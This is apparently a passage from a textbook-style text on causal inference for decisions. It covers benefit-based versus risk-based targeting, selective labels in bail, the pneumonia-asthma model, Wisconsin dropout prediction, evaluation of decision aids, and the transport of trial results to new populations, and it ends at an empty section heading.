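Doctors often start treatment when a patient's risk passes a threshold. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) tested this practice in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, using data on 10,672 people from two trials. The trials randomly assigned people a target of below 120 or below 140 for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading.

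The researchers used a causal forest to estimate how much the lower target would reduce each person's risk of cardiovascular disease. They then compared two groups. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, a later review, gives the results:

- Among people with a systolic pressure of at least 130, the lower target reduced the risk by 1.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 2.84).
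- Among people with a positive estimated benefit, it reduced the risk by 9.36 points (8.33 to 10.44).

Inoue said in an account from UCLA that the second group included a substantial number of people without high blood pressure. But a treatment can't lower a risk by more than the risk itself, so if the estimate is right, at least 9% of the group would have developed cardiovascular disease under the standard target. The group was therefore not at low risk, whatever its members' blood pressure. The result may partly show that blood pressure alone is a poor measure of risk, though the results were similar when the researchers used a cardiovascular risk score instead. The comparison also doesn't hold the number of treated people fixed, so it doesn't show how many cases each rule would prevent with the same budget.

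Inoue also describes later analyses of an Oregon experiment with Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. On average, Medicaid had no significant effect on blood pressure, but a causal forest identified improvements among people who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare. A rule that prioritised patients with the highest past costs would have put these people last. For depression, the largest benefits went to older people who already had extensive health problems. The best people to treat can therefore depend on which outcome matters most.

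### A benefit ranking in use

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied care teams that used the two kinds of ranking. Its 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State were all from the 30% at highest risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Care teams contacted patients to help with needs such as medicines, appointments and food. Teams in one set of clinics kept using a list ordered by risk, while teams in the other set switched in September 2024 to a list ordered by how much a causal forest predicted the programme would help. Only about 20% of the patients in the top third of one list were also in the top third of the other.

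Over the next four months, patients in the clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the expected 188 or so. That would be a reduction of about half from changing only the order of a list.

There are good reasons to doubt that the new list caused all of this. Clinics and the care company chose which clinics would switch, partly by how ready they were, so the study relies on the parallel trends assumption. All but one of its authors work for the company, which could profit from the algorithm. The teams engaged only 31% of the patients, and among those patients the estimated reduction was 208 visits. If the programme helped only people who took part in it, the reduction across all patients should have been about 0.31 × 208 = 64 visits, not 92. The other 28 visits suggest that something else differed between the clinics. However, the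 two sets of clinics had almost identical rates before the switch, and Sheth and colleagues found no significant difference among lower-risk patients, whom the teams did not contact.

### When a biased score chooses better

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that good decisions don't require accurate effect estimates, because a decision depends only on whether the effect is above or below a threshold. Suppose an offer is worth sending if it raises a customer's chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point, and the true effect is 3 points. An estimate of 10 points leads to the right decision and an estimate of 0 to the wrong one, even though 0 is closer to the true effect.

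The same applies to a score that doesn't estimate an effect, such as a predicted outcome. According to Fernández-Loría and Provost, ranking people by predicted outcome can be a reasonable alternative when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the decision maker needs only a ranking.

Suppose a college can phone only one of two groups of students about their aid applications. A call would raise the share who apply from 50% to 56% in group A and from 30% to 34% in group B, so the college should call group A. It first runs a trial with 400 students, in which 100 from each group get a call and 100 do not.

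| | Ranking by estimated effect | Ranking by outcome without a call, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between A and B | 2 points | 20 points |
| Standard error of the estimated difference | 9.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Chance of choosing group A | 58% | 99.8% |

The estimated effects are unbiased but so noisy that using them to choose a group is little better than tossing a coin. To choose correctly 98% of the time, the college would need a trial with about 37,000 students. The outcome without a call is a badly biased measure of the effect, but it puts the groups in the right order and is easy to measure. If group B gained more from a call, however, the college would choose the wrong group 99.8% of the time by using this ranking, and more data would make that mistake even more likely.

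Fernández-Loría and Provost found a real case of this in data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown an ad to a random 85% of nearly 14 million people. They trained a causal tree to estimate the ad's effect, and an ordinary decision tree to predict who would respond without seeing the ad. They trained the ordinary tree only on people who hadn't seen the ad, less than a sixth as many as they used for the causal tree. On held-out data, the ordinary tree was still at least as good at finding the people on whom the ad worked best, whatever share of people the company wanted to reach. A causal forest would have been less noisy than the single causal tree and might have done better.

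Athey and colleagues' work on reminders fits this account. In simulations based on their data, the simple model did well when effects varied about as much as in the original estimates, but the causal forest did best when they tripled that variation. When effects varied little, halving the number of students made the forest do worse relative to the simple model.

Confounded data can also give a useful ranking of people by how much an intervention would affect them. Facebook, for example, shows ads mainly to likely buyers, which inflates estimates of the ads' effect. If the estimates are inflated most for the people the ads influence most, the ranking may still be right. Fernández-Loría and Provost offer this as an intuition and leave the exact mathematical conditions to future work.

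A ranking can show whom to treat first, but not whether to treat anyone. The inflated estimates of lift on Facebook, for example, might have identified the right audience and still led advertisers to buy ads that weren't worth the price. Predicted outcomes alone also don't show whether the effect is larger or smaller for people with higher predictions. In Ascarza's experiments and the financial aid trial, starting with the people at highest risk was the wrong order. Fernández-Loría and Provost therefore still recommend randomised experiments to evaluate rules for choosing whom to treat, including rules based on plain predictions. Evaluating a rule usually takes much less data than training a model of individual effects.

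### Choosing between several actions

All these cases concerned who should get one particular treatment. Schools and hospitals often have several to choose from, which makes a forecast even less informative. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) models a planner who can learn one fact about each person before choosing an action. Hidden states determine each person's outcome, and each action changes one of those states at a cost.

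A hypothetical college has 1,000 students, who return for a second year only if they know enough calculus and have enough time to study. Each is missing in 20% of students, independently of the other, so 640 students have both, 160 lack only calculus, 160 lack only time, and 40 lack both. Tutoring teaches students the calculus they lack, and financial aid frees up time by letting them do less paid work. Each extra student who returns is worth 1, each action costs 0.3, and the college can take at most one action per student.

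| What the college finds out | Wrong predictions of who returns | Best use of the information | Extra students who return | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will drop out | 0 | Tutor all 360 | 160 | 52 |
| Who lacks calculus | 160 | Tutor those 200 | 160 | 100 |
| Who has calculus but lacks time | 200 | Give aid to those 160 | 160 | 112 |

In this example, the better a piece of information predicts who will leave, the less it helps the college to act. The perfect forecast has the lowest value because it doesn't show why a student will leave, so 200 of the 360 tutored students leave anyway. A calculus test is a worse predictor of who will leave, but the college can use it to decide what to do about some of them.

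Liu and colleagues prove a general result for yes-or-no states and outcomes. A perfect forecast is the most useful single measurement, regardless of what actions cost, only if one action would secure a good outcome for everyone. If no such action exists, some other measurement is better whenever an action costs less than a good outcome is worth. Forecasts can still be useful. In the example, the college gains 52 from one, and it might have no affordable way to measure anything better.

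The planner in this model also knows in advance how every state affects the outcome, and therefore what each action would do. A real college might not know whether its calculus tutoring works, and it could not learn this from a diagnostic test that shows which students lack calculus.

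## Records from hospitals, courts and schools where predictions guided decisions

Few hospitals, courts or schools know how each action they could take would affect each person. Many use predictions anyway, and they record what staff decided and what happened afterwards. Because earlier decisions affected those outcomes, the records can mislead both the people who build a model and the people who later judge whether it helped.

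### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia must decide whether to admit the patient to hospital. In the 1990s, researchers hoped to inform this decision by predicting each patient's risk of death. Patients at low risk could then stay at home, which is cheaper and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used eight methods to build models from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others.

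A rule-based model in the same project contained the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) write in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Doctors usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble and see a doctor sooner. Both explanations are based on medical judgement and were not tested.

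The prediction was therefore accurate for asthma patients who got the usual care, but it could have led to the wrong decision about where to treat them. Suppose 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. If a hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, that would include these patients, and about three times as many of them would die.

The records covered only hospital patients, so they contained no direct evidence about how anyone would have done at home. Using the predictions to choose who could stay at home meant assuming that patients who did well in hospital would also have done well at home. That assumption is plausible for a healthy 30-year-old but not for someone who did well because of intensive care.

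Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. They preferred logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a visible weight. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

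Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with a model that adds up a separate curve for each characteristic and for a few pairs of characteristics. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and anyone could inspect the curves. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

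The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had no result for a blood test called BUN, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering it to save money, the model would give its patients lower risks even though they were no healthier.

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting such curves or redrawing them by hand. This can prevent an obvious mistake, but a redrawn curve depends on an expert's opinion about what would happen without the usual care. Either change may also make the model less accurate on the test set, whose patients received the usual care. The original curve is better for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many patients will die under current care should use the model that gives asthma patients a lower risk.

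The case shows that a highly accurate model can contain a dangerous recommendation. The researchers found this one only because a less accurate model was easier to read. No asthma patient was sent home because of the neural network, so the case is not evidence of actual harm.

### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. The decision depends heavily on what they expect the defendant to do if released. A jailed defendant can't miss a court date or commit a crime in the community, so a prediction of whether the defendant would do either if released is also an estimate of what jail would prevent.

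Court records show how defendants behave after release only for those whom a judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this difficulty, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. The missing outcomes would matter less if judges released people at random, but judges can base their decisions on things they see in court that the records leave out.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge learns in court that 60 of them have strong family support and releases those 60, of whom 6 commit a crime. Of the 40 the judge jails, 20 would have committed a crime if released. A model trained on the released defendants would estimate a 10% risk for all 100, although the true average is 26%. Testing the model on released defendants would not reveal the error, because 10% of them commit a crime.

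Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this problem with the help of a feature of the courts. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. An invented example shows how this helps. Two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants:

- The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 commit a crime before trial.
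- The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 commit a crime.
- An algorithm trained on other cases ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and jails the riskiest 100. If 55 of those 100 had committed a crime, 125 crimes remain among the other 800.

The algorithm and the strict judge both release 800 people, but the algorithm's choices lead to 17% fewer crimes. This comparison does not require guessing any missing outcomes, because the algorithm jails only people whom the lenient judge released. It requires that the two judges' defendants were alike to begin with.

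In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' policy simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The gains covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while also reducing racial disparities.

These figures depend on stronger assumptions than the comparison of two judges does. Following the algorithm to jail 41.9% fewer people would mean releasing many whom judges jailed, so researchers must estimate how those people would have behaved if released. The simplest assumption is that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would jail, which allows a partial check of this assumption, but not for defendants whom every judge would jail.

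The estimate also depends on what judges are trying to achieve. A judge who cares mainly about violence may seem to make mistakes if an algorithm counts every crime equally, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues looked at different crimes and at race. The simulation shows what would happen if courts followed the algorithm, but judges can ignore it.

Differences between judges can also improve predictions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes. The corrected algorithms were more accurate and removed the discrimination the researchers had measured, in which defendants who would behave the same way got systematically different treatment.

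### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

School records eventually show nearly every pupil's outcome, whatever the staff decided. Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it uses more than 40 characteristics, including test scores, family income and school size, to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It labels about 11% of pupils as high risk and 6% as moderate risk, and the state advises schools to look at the high-risk pupils first.

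In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils who had predictions in grade 8. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

The system ranked pupils well but was too pessimistic about their chances. Among groups of pupils with an 80% graduation rate, the predicted chance was around 35% for White pupils and closer to 60% for non-White pupils. Predictions would also look too pessimistic if help from schools had worked, but these gaps between predicted and actual rates are much larger than any effect the researchers found. A school that first helped pupils with the lowest predicted chances would help White pupils before non-White pupils with the same real chance of graduating.

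Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped pupils graduate. The system labels a pupil high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating is below about 75.5%, and low-risk if it is above about 81.5%. The researchers compared the graduation rates of pupils within a percentage point on either side of each threshold, in districts whose staff logged in to the system at least once a year.

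| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| From moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. With this much uncertainty, the study would detect a true effect of 5 points only about 30% of the time, so it could also easily have missed a real benefit. Perdomo and colleagues found much the same in smaller groups of pupils and with a separate test that did not rely on the thresholds.

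These estimates apply only to pupils near a threshold, and they don't show how well tutoring or counselling works. They could also understate the system's value if counsellors used the scores, because pupils just above and below a threshold have nearly equal scores and would get similar help.

Randomised trials of other warning systems have also found little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in the schools with a warning system were chronically absent, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or low grades. Schools had struggled to put the systems into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

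### What school-level information was enough to do

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as spending, average test scores and local income, so the second model gave every pupil in the same surroundings the same score. The researchers tested both models on about 40,000 other pupils.

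| | All information | School and district information only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation rate of the 11% at highest predicted risk | 61% | 68% |
| Share of that group who are male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate of that group | 88% | 91% |

The individual model was better at finding pupils who would drop out. But if a programme raised the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any of these pupils, the less accurate model would do just as well at choosing whom to help. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150 pupils, and helping either model's group would produce about 360 extra graduates. The less accurate model would also be cheaper and easier to explain, and it could guide help that goes to whole schools, such as smaller classes.

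This argument assumes that the programme helps both groups equally. Perdomo and colleagues saw no reason to expect a significant difference, but nobody has measured the effects in these two groups. In the financial aid trial, how much a reminder helped students depended heavily on how likely they were to apply without one. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the pupils chosen by the school-level model might even gain more, because they have better attendance and marks and are closer to graduating.

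The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the test pupils were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to places such as New York City.

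### Prediction under intervention

A doctor choosing where to treat a pneumonia patient needs to know the patient's risk of death if treated in hospital and if treated at home. Prediction under intervention aims to provide both risks. For each treatment a under consideration, it estimates E[Y(a) | X], the average outcome among people with characteristics X if they all got treatment a. An estimate of the treatment effect alone would not give the patient's risk under each option.

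In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 4 million people in the UK to develop models of this kind for heart attacks and strokes. They illustrate the models with Jane, an invented 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140.

| Model and visit | Jane's 10-year risk with blood pressure drugs | Without the drugs |
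|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive model | 17.7% | 15.3% |
| Model with a causal estimate of the drugs' effect, first visit | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| Same model three months later, after the drugs lower her pressure to 120 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| Model that uses her pressure before treatment, either visit | 13.0% | 17.5% |

The ordinary model makes the blood pressure drugs look harmful, probably because doctors give them to people whose risk is already higher. Sperrin and colleagues replaced its estimate of the drugs' effect with one based on earlier published research. The revised model correctly shows the drugs lowering risk, but if the doctor enters Jane's new blood pressure at her next visit, the model counts the benefit of lower blood pressure twice, because the published estimate already includes it. Using her reading from before treatment avoids this.

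A more flexible version starts with an ordinary prediction of Jane's current risk, 16.9%, then adjusts it for a treatment's effects on her blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. The researchers assume that each extra unit of blood pressure multiplies the rate of heart attacks and strokes by 1.025. A fall of 20 units therefore divides the rate by 1.025²⁰, or about 1.64, which lowers Jane's 10-year risk to 10.7%. A statin, which lowers cholesterol, would instead reduce her risk to 12.6%. Bringing her blood pressure, weight and cholesterol all to healthy levels would reduce it to 6.2%.

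The two models scored almost the same on tests of accuracy. The ordinary model ranked people correctly by risk in 86.9% of comparable pairs and the more flexible one in 87.1%, although the two tests used slightly different outcomes. Only the more flexible model gives sensible estimates of treatment effects, which come from outside research and assumptions. These assumptions include that lowering blood pressure by a given amount has the same benefit whether a drug or a diet does it, and that the published effects apply to these patients.

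The main validation can't test those assumptions, because the researchers calculated the patients' counterfactual outcomes using the same effects they had built into the models. In a more independent check, they followed only people who stayed on a given treatment and weighted them to represent everyone. The flexible model's predicted risks did not match the outcomes. But this check was unreliable, because a few people had extremely large weights and estimates of the drugs' effects from the same records came out in the wrong direction. The accuracy of Jane's figures therefore depends on the causal estimates used to produce them.

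### Evaluating a decision aid by its effects

A prediction tool has no effect if staff ignore it, even if it correctly forecasts the outcome of every treatment. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing such a tool is a change of policy. Researchers should therefore study the prediction, the decision staff make and the person's outcome together, and compare the results with those the organisation would have got without the tool, for example by relying on judges' discretion or a fixed list of priorities.

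Liu and colleagues describe several ways in which accuracy and results can come apart:

- A hospital tool can fail on new patients. In outside tests, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. So many alerts can also lead staff to stop paying attention.
- Staff can ignore good advice. In one large pilot, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended the training or job programme with the largest estimated benefit for each unemployed person. The caseworkers mostly disregarded it.
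- A prediction tool can work as part of a larger programme. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The result applies to the whole advising programme, so it doesn't show how much the data contributed.

Records from a tool in use can show how well it ranks people, whether staff look at it and whom they treat, but finding out whether it improved outcomes also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced an algorithm for bail decisions in 2017. They also warn that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, so the whole fall can't be credited to the algorithm. Accuracy after deployment doesn't establish benefit either, because a harmful model can come to look more accurate,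 as in the radiotherapy example.

A randomised trial can measure the effect of a tool, but developers often update their models, and they can't run a new trial each time. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use data from an earlier trial to calculate a range for the average outcome under a new model. Their main assumptions are:

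- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one would have.
- Staff rely more on a model that is more accurate for the kind of person in front of them. This improves outcomes when its prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong.
- When the model raises no alert, staff act as they would without it.

Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 1. A new model would give correct alerts for 12% of people, false alerts for 8% and no alerts for the other 80%. Without the model, the average outcome is 0.70 in each group. With it, the average would stay at 0.70 for people without alerts, lie between 0.70 and 1 for people with correct alerts, and lie between 0 and 0.70 for people with false alerts. The overall average would therefore be between 0.644 and 0.736. Without the assumption that correct alerts don't lower the average and false alerts don't raise it, the range would be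 0.56 to 0.76.

A range calculated this way from data collected before anyone used a model always includes the average outcome without a model. It can therefore put limits on estimates of how much the new model might help or harm, but it can't show whether the model would help or harm. Data from a trial of an earlier model can narrow the range further because they show how people responded to actual alerts.

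Zhang and colleagues tested the method with data from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. They simulated the judges' decisions and the defendants' behaviour, so they knew the true average outcomes. For the average outcome under a retrained model, their method gave a range of 0.616 to 0.737, and the true value was 0.728. An earlier method gave a range three times as wide. When the new model raised alerts for 80% of defendants instead of the original 28%, the range from Zhang and colleagues' method widened to 0.430 to 0.761.

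A trial can show that some of the assumptions are false. For example, the first assumption fails if defendants did better with a model that was wrong about them than with one that was right. An assumption that passes such a test still may not hold for the next model. The method works best when researchers eventually learn the correct prediction for everyone, which is more realistic for a diagnosis than for bail. When Zhang and colleagues hid the correct predictions for defendants who had not been released without bail, the range in one simulation widened from 0.140 to 0.204. It still contained the true value, although the missing data broke the method's assumptions.

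## Whether results carry over to other people and places

Court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and many other datasets leave some people out altogether. Even complete data cover only certain people at a certain time, but schools, hospitals and firms usually want to know what will happen to other people.

### Two problems called selection bias

Researchers use "selection bias" for two problems. One is confounding, as when teachers gave most of the tutors to weak pupils. The other is selection into the sample, which affects who appears in the data. A lottery for tutors removes confounding, but it doesn't control who answers a survey a year later.

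Suppose a lottery gives tutors to 200 of 400 pupils. Tutoring has no effect, and half of each group pass. A researcher then surveys all 400, and everyone replies except most of the pupils who had no tutor and failed.

| | All pupils | Pupils who reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tutored, passed | 100 | 100 |
| Tutored, failed | 100 | 100 |
| Untutored, passed | 100 | 100 |
| Untutored, failed | 100 | 20 |
| Pass rate with tutoring | 50% | 50% |
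| Pass rate without tutoring | 50% | 83% |

In the survey, tutoring seems to lower the pass rate by 33 points. The researcher could correct this by counting each of the 20 replies five times, but would need to know from another source, such as the exam register, that only a fifth of the pupils in that group replied.

The false association appears because tutoring and passing both made pupils more likely to reply. A variable with two causes is a collider, and selecting cases by a collider can make its causes appear related when they are not. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this with two coins. If we keep only the tosses with at least one tail, the second coin is always tails when the first is heads, but only half the time when the first is tails. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The same effect can also explain why smoking in pregnancy seems to protect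 babies of low birthweight. Smoking and serious illness both cause low birthweight, so among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers did not smoke are more likely to be ill.

Pearl and Bareinboim distinguish between these distortions, which come from how researchers drew a sample, and real differences between populations. Because of such differences, a trial's estimate may be correct for the city where it was run and still be wrong for another city.

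### Reweighting an effect for a new population

Since tutoring adds 20 points for weak pupils and 10 for strong ones, a trial in which 20% of the pupils are weak will find an average effect of 12 points. In a population where 70% are weak, the average effect is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 points. The general formula is

average effect in the new population = Σ τ(x) P*(x),

where τ(x) is the trial's estimate of the effect among people with characteristics x, and P*(x) is their share of the new population. In practice, an analyst can give each weak pupil in the trial a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each strong pupil a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

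The formula requires two assumptions. First, the trial must include people with every value of x found in the new population, because weighting can't make up for a missing group. Second, among people with the same x, the average effect must be the same in both populations. Outcomes can still differ. If the new population's exam is harder and lowers every pass rate by 10 points, with or without tutoring, the effect of tutoring on the pass rate is unchanged.

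The second assumption can fail even for a characteristic that predicts the effect well. Suppose the trial recorded only whether pupils failed a placement test, and all the weak pupils failed while all the strong ones passed. Another school sets a harder test, and 70% of its pupils fail, although only 20% are weak. Reweighting by test result would give an estimate of 17 points for that school, but the true effect there is 12.

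Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, but the researchers recorded only language skills, which tend to go with age. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same ages but acquire the skills earlier, and needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older. No one can tell which is the case from data on skills, treatment and outcomes.

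The analyst therefore needs to know why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with an extra marker, S, pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A variable without a marker is one that the analyst assumes works the same way in both. Reweighting by x is valid if, once we set the treatment and know x, learning which population a person belongs to tells us nothing more about the outcome:

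P(y | do(treatment), x, S) = P(y | do(treatment), x).

*Transportability without Graphs* (2025), like other work on this subject, calls a set of characteristics that meets this condition "s-admissible".

Pearl and Bareinboim also give a more general condition. An effect is transportable if the rules for manipulating the do-operator can turn it into an expression where S appears only in terms without a "do". The analyst can estimate those terms by observing the new population, and the rest from the trial. Pearl and Bareinboim had proved in 2012 that when this condition fails, the overall effect of a treatment cannot be transported unless the analyst adds assumptions.

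When a treatment changes the trait used for weighting, the weights should be the shares of treated people with each value of that trait, rather than the shares in the whole population. Suppose a drug brings cholesterol down to normal in 80% of patients in a trial, and patients on the drug have a 5% risk of a heart attack if their cholesterol is normal and 10% if it is not. Their overall risk is 6%. In a new population, only 40% of patients who take the drug reach normal cholesterol, so their risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%. This calculation assumes that the populations differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and that no hidden factor affects both whether people take the drug and their cholesterol.

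### When the first trials take place in the best sites

Repeating a trial in many places helps only if those places resemble the ones where people will use the results. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) tested this with 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households, of a programme run by the American company Opower. Electricity utilities sent households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save.

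Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for characteristics such as electric heating, house size and swimming pools. The predicted savings were about 1.9% or 1.7% of electricity use, depending on the method, but the later trials averaged 1.26%. In a nationwide programme, this error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

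Adjustment did not help, because the unadjusted average in the first ten trials was already about 1.7%. One method made the prediction worse because electrically heated homes had saved more in the early trials and the later sites had more of them, so it predicted larger savings there. Across the 101 later sites, predicted and actual effects were uncorrelated.

Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more. For-profit utilities tended to join later and had smaller effects. Many utilities also started with households that used a lot of electricity, and so had more to save, and added others later. It is usually sensible to start where a programme works best, but doing so made the early results a poor guide to the rest of the country.

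This is one programme, and selection could have the opposite effect elsewhere. For example, organisations keen to run trials may already have other good programmes, which leave less room for improvement. But Allcott describes a similar pattern in surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Two large trials in the 1990s accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part.

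The difficulty of applying trial results to other places is not a reason to prefer observational estimates. In the Opower data, trial results from other sites predicted a site's effect more accurately than non-experimental estimates from the site itself.

### Why causal predictors might work better in new places

Predictions also have to work in new places, and many researchers have hoped that causal knowledge would help. They expect the way causes produce an outcome to stay the same from place to place, while other associations change. For example, a model that predicts skin cancer from sun exposure and family history might work in any country, but adding the colour of a mole as a predictor might make it fail where people have a different skin tone.

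In 2016 the statistician Jonas Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. It looks for sets of features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every group of training data, such as different hospitals or states. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust, 2026) notes that the principle depends on restrictive assumptions, such as that there are no hidden confounders. A later method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), transforms the features so that a single predictor is best in every group.

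In theory, if the data include all the outcome's direct causes and the process that produces the outcome stays the same, the best predictor based on those causes has the smallest possible worst-case error, however much the features change.

A prediction with this guarantee can be less accurate than one without it. Suppose an outcome Y equals a cause C plus random influences with a variance of 1, and a symptom S equals Y plus noise, also with a variance of 1. Predicting Y from C alone gives a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. The best prediction from both is (C + S)/2, which has an error of 0.5. In a new hospital where the symptom's noise has variance v, the error of this prediction is (1 + v)/4, which is 1 when v is 3 and 2.5 when v is 9. Using only the cause is therefore safer against a very large change in the noise, but less accurate unless the noise variance at least triples.

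### Sixteen tests of the idea

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the question in their title, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, on 16 real prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as different groups of patients, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in another.

They used published research and expert advice to sort the features. For predicting diabetes, for example, there were 25 features:

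- Four were clearly causes, including education and having been a smoker.
- Another 13 were arguably causes, including obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but which people may also change after a diagnosis.
- Six were effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

The main results come from about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models given every available feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original domains and the new one. In every task except hospital mortality, they also lost no more accuracy in the new domain than models given only the clear causes, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less. In the hospital mortality task, the causal model lost less accuracy because it predicted the more common outcome for almost everyone.

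In the five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could identify effects of the outcome, adding even these features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. IRM and similar methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the clear and arguable causes. Algorithms for discovering causes from data usually failed to identify any.

The comparison with clear causes is a somewhat unfair test of the theory, which assumes that the model has all the causes. The strict lists probably left some out, and in seven tasks the models that used them did little more than predict the more common outcome. Models that used the wider lists did much better, and their loss of accuracy in new domains was usually indistinguishable from that of models with every feature. But they never clearly beat the models with every feature, even though the wider lists should have included most of the causes in the data.

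Nastl and Hardt don't think their results contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that the changes between domains may be too small for causal predictors to have an advantage. If two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of the outcome in both, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other. Larger changes might favour causal methods. One future test they suggest would use the pneumonia data, where a model trained on hospital patients would have to predict who would survive at home.

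A few labelled cases from the new place can help an analyst decide which features to trust. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear regression, reliably choosing the better of two candidate models takes on the order of 1/Δ such cases, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new place. A difference of 0.01 would take around a hundred cases. Causal knowledge is most useful when the places differ greatly, because large changes between places tend to create large differences in error.

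### Hidden confounders that differ between places

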